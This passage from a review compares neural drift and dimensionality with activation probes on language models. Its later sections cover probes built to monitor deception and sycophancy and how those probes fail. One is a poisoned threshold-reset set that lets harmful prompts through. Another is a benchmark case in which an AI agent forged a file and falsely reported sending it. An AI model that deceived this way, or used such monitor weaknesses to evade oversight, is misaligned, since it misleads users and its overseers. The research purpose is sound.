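A developer who fits a probe once and then deploys it needs the kind of stability described in the first row, but Gallego and colleagues' main result is evidence for the kind in the last row.

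### Motor neurons that hardly change

There is some evidence for the first kind in the motor system too. Jensen and colleagues trained six rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and recorded continuously from the motor cortex or from the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper structure involved in learned movements. They tracked individual neurons, 49 of them for at least two weeks, and found that these neurons kept firing in much the same pattern relative to the lever presses. Aligning the recordings with CCA didn't make them more similar, which suggests there was little drift to correct. *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* also reports stable activity in individually tracked neurons of the mouse motor cortex over more than a month.

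Jensen and colleagues did find slow drift. They estimated that the similarity between a motor cortex neuron's current and earlier activity decays with a time constant of about 75 days, a fall of 17% in two weeks. At that rate, almost no similarity would be left after a year. But they tracked no neuron for longer than 44 days, and the rats' movements also changed slightly over that time. Neural activity changed more between days on which the movements changed more, and a simulation in which behaviour fully determined neural activity produced a similarly strong relationship. Much of the drift may therefore reflect changes in the rats' behaviour.

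If monkeys' motor neurons are as stable as those of rats, Gallego and colleagues were mostly correcting for changes in which neurons their electrodes recorded, and the brain's own subspace may have stayed the same. The parietal cortex may be different, although Rule and colleagues also used a different recording technique and task.

### Subspaces that rotate within half an hour

Several recent models treat drift as a gradual rotation. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* cites earlier findings that session-to-session changes within one brain region are consistent with transformations that preserve the geometry of the activity while individual neurons change their tuning.

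Lee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Stiefel Manifold Dynamical Systems for Tracking Representational Drift*, built a statistical model in which the subspace can drift during a session. A few hidden variables x follow the same linear rule throughout the session. The recorded activity is y = Cx plus noise, where the columns of C are perpendicular unit vectors that can rotate slightly between blocks of trials. In recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, this model predicted held-out trials better than a version with a fixed C. The maximum rotation of individual directions ranged from 13° to 50° over 24 minutes in the monkey, and from 37° to 67° over about 30 minutes in a rodent making choices by licking.

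When a direction rotates by an angle θ, a readout fixed along the old direction picks up a fraction cos θ of the signal, which is 97% at 13°, 64% at 50° and 39% at 67°. Lee and colleagues found that the directions most useful for predicting the monkey's movements or the rodent's choices tended to rotate least.

Rotation can also make activity that has few dimensions at any moment appear to have many over a whole session. In a simulation with two hidden variables, Lee and colleagues found that the model with a fixed C kept improving as they added dimensions beyond two, because it needed the extra ones to cover the positions that the subspace passed through.

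Rotations this fast seem to contradict the weeks of stability that Jensen and colleagues found, but the activity may fluctuate around a stable average. Jensen and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over a whole day, and found that neurons recorded for shorter periods appeared to drift faster, as we would expect from temporary changes in attention or motivation. The monkey data come from a single session after a brain lesion. Lee and colleagues' model also assumes that the hidden variables always follow the same rule, so it can't show whether that rule changed too.

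Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, simulated how a readout could follow a moving subspace. Their learning rule continually re-estimates the directions along which a network's activity varies most, expresses the activity in those coordinates, and corrects a small set of readout weights by comparing the output with a target. It works if the subspace moves slowly compared with the tracking. The need for a target would make the rule hard to use in an activation monitor, which rarely receives feedback during a conversation on whether its last reading was right.

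### Fixed weights and changing context

A deployed language model avoids some of the difficulties neuroscientists face. Its weights are fixed, and researchers can record every unit, whereas electrodes lose track of some neurons over time. The same prompt gives the same activations a year later, apart from small numerical differences, so a probe that worked on that prompt will still work on it.

Even in models of the brain, though, a representation can change while the connections stay fixed. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* describes a simulated circuit in which this happens because neurons become more or less excitable, which changes their tuning. In a language model, earlier text has a comparable effect and can act within minutes, as when a few turns of conversation reversed Lampinen and colleagues' factuality readout.

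Even text with no particular content can affect a probe. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of adapting Gemma 2 2B to a classification task by changing only its prompt. As a control, it tested unoptimised padding of the same length. The padding alone moved the activations and made probes transfer less well. It also lowered the model's performance on the task, so the probes may have done worse partly because the model no longer represented some of the information. In the early layers, most of the movement was a shift shared by all inputs, which a developer could correct by subtracting an average. In later layers, the rest of the movement differed between inputs and spread over many dimensions.

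Drift across a context is also harder to correct than drift in a brain. Gallego and colleagues could treat every difference in neural activity between two days as drift to be removed, because the monkeys made the same movements on both. In a conversation, the model's behaviour changes along with its activations, and that change may be what a monitor is supposed to detect.

The nearest counterpart to drift over months occurs when a developer trains a model further and keeps using the old probe. In Dingeto (2026), *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Dingeto restored them in all nine cases with an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant shift), fitted without labels to the old and new models' activations on the same inputs. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so the rotation-only models of drift that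 neuroscientists have used would have been too restrictive here.

Realignment can't always help, because further training can also remove information or make it harder to read. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The score of a probe fitted before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each stage recovered only about half of that loss, as the score still fell to 0.792.

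A realigned probe can also rank cases correctly but raise too many or too few false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes for harmful prompts before and after updates to 16 public models. They had set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After one update, the probe flagged 15% of them, although it still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. Realigning the activations by ridge regression preserved the ranking, but the false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons. With a map closer to a pure rotation, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27. Choosing a new threshold by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the updated model brought the average rate within a few per cent of its target.

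### Could reference questions realign a probe?

These methods suggest a way to correct a probe during a conversation. A developer would choose a set of reference questions and record the model's activations on them with no earlier text. Later, a program would add the same questions to a temporary copy of the context, as Ding and colleagues did with their own questions. The two activations for each question would form a pair, like two recordings of the same moment of a reach. A map fitted to these pairs would convert later activations into the coordinates the probe was trained on.

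Realigning a monitor after the context changes is a proposal, not an established method. Dingeto and Shire and Kim tested realignment after changes to the weights, not the context. Xu and colleagues came closer with their rotation between two sets of examples, but they weren't trying to correct a monitor.

The scheme is more practical if the representation has few dimensions, because fitting the map then takes fewer reference questions. An affine map between activations of 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million coefficients, and fitting it without further assumptions takes at least 4,097 questions. If ten components were enough, the map would have 110 coefficients and need at least 11 questions, although a reliable fit would need more. Gallego and colleagues could fit their transformations to many moments from every reach, whereas each reference question here supplies only one pair of activations.

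Choosing the questions is harder. The reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found did not affect general science questions, so a map fitted only to such questions would change little and leave the reversal in place. Adding questions on the topic might not help either. The map would have to leave the factuality reading unchanged for the general questions but reverse its sign for the topic questions. No linear map of that reading can do both, even with a second coordinate that only indicates the topic. The map would need some other direction that still represented the truth about the topic. If such a direction existed, the developer could train a new probe on it instead.

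For values and personas, realignment could remove the signal the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose a user has persuaded a model to act as a ruthless negotiator. Its activations on the reference questions will probably shift towards that character. A map that returns them to their original positions would also shift the conversation's activations back, and the monitor would report the default assistant. To avoid this, the developer could fit the map to ordinary conversations of similar length and format, in which the persona hasn't changed, then apply it to the monitored conversation. That would correct for effects such as padding while leaving a change of persona visible.

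Developers could also use reference questions only to reset the threshold, as in Shire and Kim's study. This needs much less data, but it works only if the probe still ranks cases correctly, so it wouldn't fix a reversal. An attacker might also be able to exploit it. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored harmless prompts with selected harmful ones, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Users can't edit a developer's reference questions, but they write much of the context in which the model would answer those questions.

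To test the map, researchers could fit it on half of the reference questions and check whether it improves the probe's accuracy on the other half, late in long conversations. They would also have to apply the same map to conversations in which a system prompt has deliberately set a value or persona, and check that the monitor still detects that value or persona.

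## How the dimension of brain activity depends on task and sample size

Correcting a readout for drift is easier if the activity has few dimensions, and ten components were enough to do this for monkeys reaching towards targets. But recordings from the visual cortex contain reliable signals in thousands of dimensions. Much of the difference comes from what the subjects were doing, how much the experimenters recorded and how they counted dimensions.

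### One subspace for several movements

Recordings from a monkey that only reaches for a few targets can't show whether its motor cortex uses the same dimensions for other movements. For *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (2018), Gallego, Perich and colleagues recorded from the hand area of the motor cortex in three monkeys that performed several tasks. In some tasks, the monkeys controlled a cursor by moving the wrist or by pushing with it while it was held still. In others, they squeezed a tube, or picked up a ball and dropped it elsewhere. The electrodes recorded about 66 units at a time, each a neuron or a few neighbouring neurons.

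The activity of individual units differed greatly between tasks. The correlation between a unit's activity in two tasks averaged 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks. The subspaces changed much less. The 12-dimensional subspace that PCA found for each task captured an average of 73.4% of that task's variance. A subspace fitted to one task captured 83% as much of a second task's variance as the second task's own subspace did.

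The angles between the subspaces were also small, averaging 8°, 11° and 15° for the three best-matched pairs of directions. Gallego and colleagues compared these angles with those from artificial data that kept the timing of the activity but not the relationships between units. Such data would give angles below about 31°, 39° and 45° only one time in a thousand.

For the wrist tasks, a single 12-dimensional subspace captured nearly as much variance as ordinary PCA. Some of its components followed the same course in every task, and these accounted for 59% of the variance in one monkey and 66% in another. Most of the activity therefore differed little between tasks, even though the tasks required different muscle activity. If prompted behaviours share a subspace in the same way, activity in it would be present under every prompt, so a monitor would have to read the position within the subspace.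 All of these tasks used the hand and wrist, so the activity for less similar movements might overlap less.

### Learning inside and outside the subspace

A brain–computer interface lets experimenters test whether an animal can produce brain activity outside its usual subspace. They choose the decoder that converts activity into cursor movement, so they can change which patterns the animal has to produce. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* (Wärnberg and Kumar, 2019) describes such an experiment by Sadtler and colleagues (2014). Monkeys quickly learned a new decoder if it required only patterns inside the existing subspace, but learned much more slowly or not at all if it required patterns outside it.

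Suppose two of three recorded neurons always fire at the same rate, while the third varies independently. The activity then lies in a plane. If the first two neurons moved the cursor sideways and the third moved it upwards, an experimenter could swap these effects. The monkey would have to learn which pattern to use for each direction, but it could already produce both. If the cursor instead followed the difference between the first two neurons' firing rates, it wouldn't move until the monkey learned to fire them at different rates.

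Wärnberg and Kumar used simulated networks to explain why the second kind of learning is harder. Each network had 1,000 neurons and held two variables in memory. One matrix, Φ, reads the variables from the activity, and another, K, feeds them back to the neurons, so the connections are W = KΦ. Rotating the variables within their plane by a matrix Q changes K to KQ and Φ to QᵀΦ. Their product is still KΦ because QQᵀ is the identity, so the network needs almost no rewiring. When they moved the plane itself, the new connections were almost uncorrelated with the old ones. This explains the monkeys' difficulty only if larger changes in connections take longer to learn, and if the low dimension comes from the local circuit rather than from its inputs.

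A prompt can't change a model's weights, so it resembles the easier case. The simplified in-context learner in Kwon and colleagues' theory has a similar limit, since it could handle new mixtures of its training tasks but not tasks outside their span. The parallel with monkeys is loose, because a monkey can practise for weeks and its neural connections can change.

### Thousands of dimensions in the visual cortex

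Natural scenes vary in many more respects than reaching and grasping do. Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at images. The variance of the nth principal component followed a power law, falling roughly as 1/n. Such a spectrum has no point where the signal stops and the remaining components become negligible.

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) found a power law in people too. Each participant saw about 10,000 photographs of natural scenes, several times each, in a brain scanner. The researchers used some of the images to find directions along which responses to repeated viewings agreed, then measured the agreement along those directions on other images. Noise differs from one viewing to the next, so on average it contributes nothing to this measure, whereas ordinary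 PCA would have counted it along with the responses to the images.

The responses followed a power law from the first dimension to nearly the ten-thousandth. Most of these dimensions were too weak to detect individually, so Gauthaman and colleagues averaged them in groups. After they rotated one person's responses to match another's, the two people shared many of the weaker dimensions as well as the strong ones. They conclude that the visual cortex has no well-defined number of dimensions, and that published estimates probably reflect the number of images or recording channels. A frontal brain region had a spectrum of similar shape at about a tenth of the strength, so the shape may not be specific to vision.

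A power law can still give a very low dimension count. For one participant, the fitted variance of the nth dimension fell as n^−1.6, although the exponent depends on how it is estimated. If 10,000 dimensions followed this law exactly, their participation ratio would be about 4.5. Four components would hold 70% of the variance, about 80 would hold 95%, and more than 800 would hold 99%. An experimenter who reported only the first two figures would call the representation low-dimensional, although thousands of dimensions carry information about the image.

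### Why the participation ratio levels off

The count also depends on how many neurons the experimenters record. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, explain this dependence by rewriting the participation ratio in terms of the neurons' variances and covariances:

D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

Here N is the number of neurons, v is the spread of their variances, m is the average covariance between pairs of neurons and s is the spread of those covariances. v, m and s are all relative to the average variance. Each new neuron adds a possible dimension, but it also adds a covariance with every neuron already in the recording. As N grows, the covariances dominate and D approaches 1/(m² + s²).

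For example, suppose that v and m are zero and s is 0.05, so the typical correlation between two neurons is weak. The participation ratio is 80 for 100 neurons, 286 for 1,000 and 385 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 400. The same brain area would therefore appear to use 80% of the available dimensions if an experimenter recorded 100 neurons, but less than 4% if they recorded 10,000.

Dahmen and colleagues applied the formula to 26 recordings from the visual cortex of mice facing a blank grey screen, each covering 125 to 520 neurons. They predict that the participation ratio would level off in the hundreds by the time a few thousand neurons are recorded. The prediction assumes that unrecorded neurons have the same covariance statistics as recorded ones. They tested the extrapolation on separate recordings of up to about 10,000 neurons in the frontal cortex, where estimates from 275 neurons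 agreed well with the values measured from the larger samples.

They attribute the spread of covariances, s, to recurrence, meaning that neurons in the same area excite and inhibit one another. If these connections are strong, one neuron affects another through many long chains of intermediate neurons. The chains differ from pair to pair, so some pairs become positively correlated and others negatively. Dahmen and colleagues summarise the strength of recurrence in a number R, where activity becomes unstable at R = 1. For a whole network,

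D / N = (1 − R²)²

The participation ratio is 13% of the number of neurons at R = 0.8, 3.6% at 0.9, and less than 1% at 0.95. Each recording was sorted into states with different patterns of firing, and R was estimated to be above 0.8 in 93% of the states. In this range, small changes in R have large effects on the dimension, which could explain why it differed by around half between states of the same brain.

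### Do other counts level off too?

The participation ratio might level off simply because it gives little weight to small variances. Dahmen and colleagues therefore also counted the components needed to explain 70% of the variance in simulated networks of 10,000 neurons. This count also levelled off when recurrence was strong, and both measures kept growing almost in proportion to the number of neurons when it was weak, so recurrence alone doesn't make the two measures diverge.

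A long tail of small variances does. The table gives both measures for spectra in which the nth variance is exactly 1/n.

| Number of components | Participation ratio | Components needed for 70% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 | 106 |
| 10,000 | 58 | 531 |
| 100,000 | 89 | 2,659 |

Each tenfold increase multiplies the 70% count by about five but the participation ratio by less than two.

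Recordings from almost the whole brain of larval zebrafish suggest that real activity may behave more like this table than the simulated networks. Wang and colleagues found that the participation ratio rose with the number of neurons and then reached a maximum. But when they plotted the variances against rank as a fraction of the number of neurons, the spectrum had nearly the same shape in random samples of different sizes. If the shape stayed exactly the same, and 10% of the components accounted for 70% of the variance in one sample, 10% would do so in samples of any size. The number of components required would then grow in proportion to the sample while the participation ratio stayed the same. Wang and colleagues also report that a randomly connected recurrent network doesn't reproduce this constant shape.

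Experiments haven't settled which account is right for the mouse cortex. Both measures were still rising over the range that Dahmen and colleagues recorded, and they have no formula for extrapolating the 70% count. They also acknowledge that a count of every statistically significant dimension, however small its variance, might not level off.

The two measures could also diverge in a language model. If the variances between personas have a long tail, adding prompts for new personas could keep raising the number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance long after the participation ratio has almost stopped changing.

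### Stimuli can lower the dimension

Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that activity in the taste area of rats' brains has fewer dimensions after a taste, even though the brain then seems to have more to represent. They compared five seconds of activity recorded between trials with the five seconds after a salty, sweet, sour or bitter liquid reached the rat's tongue. The participation ratio grew in proportion to the number of neurons in both periods, but more slowly after a taste.

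The steady growth is compatible with an upper limit, because the 27 groups of neurons averaged only about six neurons each. Mazzucato and colleagues show that if every pair has the same correlation ρ, the participation ratio can't exceed 1/ρ². With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 100, far too high to detect with six neurons. If the neurons form Q clusters, with correlations only inside each cluster, the limit is Q times higher. Their simulated network of clustered neurons reproduced the slower growth during stimuli.

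This result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' bound, which limits how many dimensions a task can produce but doesn't imply that a resting brain has fewer. The result complicates comparisons between prompts, because a prompt that gives a model a demanding role might lower the dimension of its activations by making its replies more alike.

### Untangling during in-context learning

Examples in a prompt appear to lower the dimension of a language model's activations when the model learns from them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, took their approach from research on vision. Neuroscientists describe object recognition as untangling, because views of two objects start out mixed together in the retina's activity and later stages of processing separate them until a flat boundary can divide one object's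 views from the other's.

To control how tangled the categories were, Xiong and colleagues defined them from the model's own activations:

1. They recorded a model's activation for each sentence in a dataset, most often short descriptions of morally acceptable or unacceptable behaviour.
2. They chose a direction, such as the first or the 128th principal component, and labelled each sentence by which side of zero it fell on.
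3. They gave the model a long series of sentences with these labels and asked it to label a new one.

They repeated this with eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, at five layers of each. The models learned labels based on the first eight or so components much better than labels based on the 32nd, 128th or 512th. They also learned labels well when these were based on a direction fitted to the dataset's original labels. By construction, a linear probe on the original activations could recover any of these labels, including those the models failed to learn. So a model can have difficulty using information that a researcher can easily read from its activations.

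In this experiment, as in Sadtler and colleagues', learning was easier along directions that already accounted for much of the activity. But the monkeys had to produce unusual patterns, while the models only had to detect small differences between sentences.

Xiong and colleagues measured the final-layer activations for the two categories as the number of examples increased. When learning succeeded, each category became more compact and lower-dimensional, and the two became easier to separate with a flat boundary. These measures hardly changed when learning failed. The correlation between accuracy and dimension was −0.87 across models, layers, directions and numbers of examples.

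The correlation doesn't establish that a lower dimension helps the model learn. The final layer prepares the model's answer, so activations for the two categories would form two groups as its label predictions became more confident, even if a lower dimension didn't help. The pooled figure also combines easy and hard directions, and short and long prompts.

Xiong and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning rules applied to the same activations. The models' answers best matched a rule that averages the examples of each category and assigns a new sentence to the nearer average. Some other rules made more accurate predictions from these activations, so the models weren't using all the information available to them. A developer who measures the dimension after five examples may find a different one after 200.

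### Comparing the figures for language models

The experiments on language models have produced counts from one to more than a thousand.

| Study | Dimension | What the number counts | Prompts and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 68–73 | Directions that hold 98% of the squared covariation with the correct answers' output vectors, then tested by patching | 12 examples of one of 34 relations; Llama-3-8B |
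| de Senneville and colleagues | About 10 | Participation ratio of a linear map trained to separate classes | Nine labelled images from three classes; Ministral 3 (3B) |
| Xu and colleagues | About 1,180 | Patterns that match across layers better than shuffled data | Descriptions of everyday objects; Llama-3.1 70B |
| Lu and colleagues | 4, 8 and 19 | Components needed for 70% of the variance between average activations | 275 characters set by system prompts; Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B |
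| Wang and colleagues, safety refusal | 1 | Fewest directions that reliably control the behaviour | Harmful and harmless requests; Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Wang and colleagues, general refusal | More than 5 | The same | Harmless requests with and without an order to refuse; the same models |

The table does not show that characters take fewer dimensions than factual relations, or that refusal is simpler than either. A single direction can switch refusal on and off even if refusals vary along hundreds of directions. "More than 5" is also uncertain, because a different choice of directions might have succeeded with fewer.

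The number of dimensions needed from the same activations can depend on what they are used for. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used language models' activations to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech. A subspace with 1–3% of the dimensions, which would be about 40 to 120 directions for an activation of 4,096 numbers, predicted brain activity as well as the full activations did. Matching that accuracy with principal components took substantially more dimensions, because the directions with the most variance weren't the ones that best predicted brain activity.

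Even with one dataset and one measure, the measured dimension depends on how researchers prepare the data. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering a model towards one behaviour changes others. The participation ratio of these effects was about 2.3, but it rose to about five when the effects on each behaviour were rescaled to have equal variance, because a few highly sensitive behaviours no longer dominated the total.

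Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied the part of the residual stream most closely tied to the next token in 18 models. With prompts that called for a one-token answer, this part had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, whatever the width of the model. The number depended on how many distinctions the prompts required the model to make. Disturbing the thousands of remaining directions also disrupted the text, so the low dimension of this part doesn't mean that the rest of the activation has no effect.

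The similar dimension counts reported for brains and models also come from different kinds of data. Gallego and colleagues found that 12 dimensions explained 73% of the variance in monkeys' moment-to-moment brain activity, recorded from about 66 units during a few movements. Lu and colleagues found that 8 or 19 dimensions explained 70% of the variance among averages over many model replies, using every coordinate of one layer.

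Converting the counts to percentages doesn't help. Twelve dimensions are 18% of 66 units, while 19 are 0.2% of Llama's 8,192. The 18% would probably shrink if the electrodes recorded more neurons, and the 0.2% could change if Lu and colleagues added more characters. Plotting dimension against the number of characters, alongside a matching plot for unrelated prompts, would be more informative than either percentage.

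## How well activation readouts detect prompted behaviour

A developer can test a monitor without knowing how many dimensions a behaviour occupies. The test needs examples of the behaviour, comparable examples without it, and a probe that scores both. Most of these tests concern deception, partly because it is easy to use a system prompt to instruct a model to deceive.

### Training on instructed pairs

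Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the usual training method in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied it to Gemma 2 9B as follows:

1. They took about 200 short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. They inserted each statement as the model's reply, once under a system prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once under a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one.
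3. They recorded the activation at layer 20 for every token of the reply except the last five. The probe therefore gets "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the statement true or false.
4. They fitted a logistic regression to predict which system prompt the model had received.

The reply is identical in both conditions, so the probe can't succeed by recognising its words. But the researchers supplied the reply, so the model doesn't generate a lie in either condition. The probe learns to distinguish which instruction came earlier in the context, and it detects deception only if lies the model generates itself change the activations in a similar way.

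Researchers usually grade such a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the share of pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply in which the deceptive reply scores higher. Suppose three deceptive replies score 9, 6 and 4, and two honest ones score 5 and 1. The deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The curve plots the share of deceptive replies caught against the share of honest replies wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging falls.

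According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new tests of strategic deception. But Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained this way also flagged many passages of innocent fiction. In another case, a system prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation as its spokesperson, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

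A probe can also learn the template of the lies. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B's honest and false answers about geography, which then perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed a similar template, so the probe may have detected the template. Success on a new subject is weak evidence that a probe detects dishonesty if the lies still follow the same template.

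Testing on more examples of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes two probes that were both perfect on held-out examples in which the model had followed its instructions. On a different set of trials, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. When a model always complies, a statement's truth and the answer the model was told to give can be perfectly correlated, so accuracy on those examples can't show which of them a probe tracks.

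### Different probes for different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten datasets of the model's own replies. Its AUROC was 0.984 for a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374 for a test that pressured the model to deny facts it knew. On that test, the probe did worse than chance, scoring the honest reply higher in about 63% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive reply.

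They then trained probes with other pairs of system prompts, including 16 that each described a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or a white lie.

| Probe | Average AUROC over the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best deception-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

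The last figure is optimistic because the highest of many scores will beat the average even if the probes differ only by luck. But luck doesn't explain all of the best probe's advantage. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated test sets for the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them but was among the top three on only eight. So naming the kind of deception in advance helps a developer choose a probe, but doesn't reliably identify the best one.

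Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, also gave similar scores, with pairwise correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. A few directions might therefore cover many named kinds of deception, although one direction evidently doesn't cover them all.

Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each of ten datasets and tested it on the rest of that dataset. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain a linear signal that separates the two classes in nearly every dataset, although some of that signal may come from quirks of the dataset. The hard part is finding the right direction without examples of the deception that the developer wants to catch.

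The training prompts affect a probe's performance more than any other choice. Across 2,000 probes, the pair of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the choice of factual statements 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive and not the content of a statement. We would expect the same result if each probe picked up other effects of its training prompts, such as the role they assign.

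### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy outside the training data

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, using five trained probes for each. The probes differ in how they find a direction and how they combine tokens. The table gives the best AUROC of the five, first on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data and then on data from other sources.

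| Behaviour | Training kind | New data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | AI Liar: same reply, different system prompt | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Roleplaying: same system prompt, different reply | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | Real conversations with an assistant | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | Claims about arithmetic | 0.879 |

The two deception tests differ in what makes a reply deceptive. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies are identical, and only the situation described in the system prompt makes one of them a lie. In Roleplaying, both replies follow the same prompt, which gives a character a reason to lie, but only one reply is a lie. The probes could therefore be much better at recognising a deceptive set-up than a deceptive reply. Recognising the reply is more useful, because a developer can often find the set-up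 by reading the system prompt.

Earlier researchers got better results with larger models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying in Llama 3.3 70B, and Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap. Model size is a less convincing explanation for the high-stakes probes, which are meant to detect conversations where the model's answer could have serious consequences. An earlier high-stakes probe in a 70-billion-parameter model scored about 0.96, around 0.2 higher than a similar probe in Bajwa and Poesio's study on the same real conversations. But when the earlier researchers varied only the model, moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the score only from 0.887 to 0.916, so differences in training data or method probably matter too.

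The probe may owe part of its sycophancy result to detecting mere agreement. In these examples a professor states a belief, and the reply counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a false one. Bajwa and Poesio included some cases in which the professor was right, so 29% of the non-sycophantic training replies also agree. A probe that detected only agreement would rank the other 71% below the sycophantic replies and tie on the 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic examples have the same mix, the best probe's 0.879 is barely better than that. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't test for this possibility. Comparing the probe's scores on sycophantic and justified agreement would show whether it distinguishes them.

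Developers rarely have enough real examples of the behaviours they most want to detect. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that developers almost always train probes on conversations written by a language model. These conversations may share a format that real ones lack, as the high-stakes training prompts probably did.

### AgentDecept

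*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested deception that arises during a task without any instruction to lie. Its benchmark gives AI agents tasks in simulated email, shopping and other applications, and puts them under pressure from the context, such as a notice from an authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. An honest response is always possible. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent reported the problem, while another wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and said it had sent the label.

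A judge model compared each agent's reports with the record of what it had observed and done. The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most deceptive runs involved falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts. In most of the others, the agent left out something it knew, and in a few it used evasive wording.

Zhang and colleagues then trained linear probes and tested them on real Gemini runs, which they call trajectories. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 trajectories with falsification and 295 without. The share it caught depended heavily on the threshold:

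| False-positive rate on neutral turns | Falsification caught | Any of the three kinds caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The 56.8% figure represents 21 of the 37 positive trajectories, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 71%. A detector can have a high AUROC but a low catch rate at strict thresholds, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones far too lenient to use.

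Zhang and colleagues count false positives by turn but catches by trajectory, and trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns. If each neutral turn independently had a 2% chance of a false alarm, 28% of honest 16-turn trajectories would contain at least one. The AUROC of 0.979 suggests that the real figure is much lower, because it leaves an area of only 0.021 above the curve. If a threshold catches 56.8% of deceptive trajectories and flags a share f of honest ones, no stricter threshold can catch more than 56.8%, so the area above the curve is at least f × 0.432. This means f can't exceed 4.9%, provided the AUROC was calculated over whole trajectories.

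Gemini was the agent that deceived, but its weights aren't public, so Zhang and colleagues fed its transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations as it read them. A model can detect that a report contradicts an earlier error message without sharing the internal state of the model that wrote the report. The experiment therefore shows that activations can help to check a transcript for false claims, but it doesn't show that a deceiving model's own activations would reveal the deception.

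### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves deception, and a probe flags 57% of the deceptive conversations and 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 57 of them. It also wrongly flags 1,998 of the other 99,900. Only 57 of the 2,055 flagged conversations, or about 3%, are deceptive.

In Zhang and colleagues' test data, where 11% of the trajectories contained falsification, the same detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate would make 78% of alarms correct. The share is lower in the first case because falsification is much rarer there, not because the probe is worse. If the probe flagged 4.9% of honest conversations in that case instead of 2%, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

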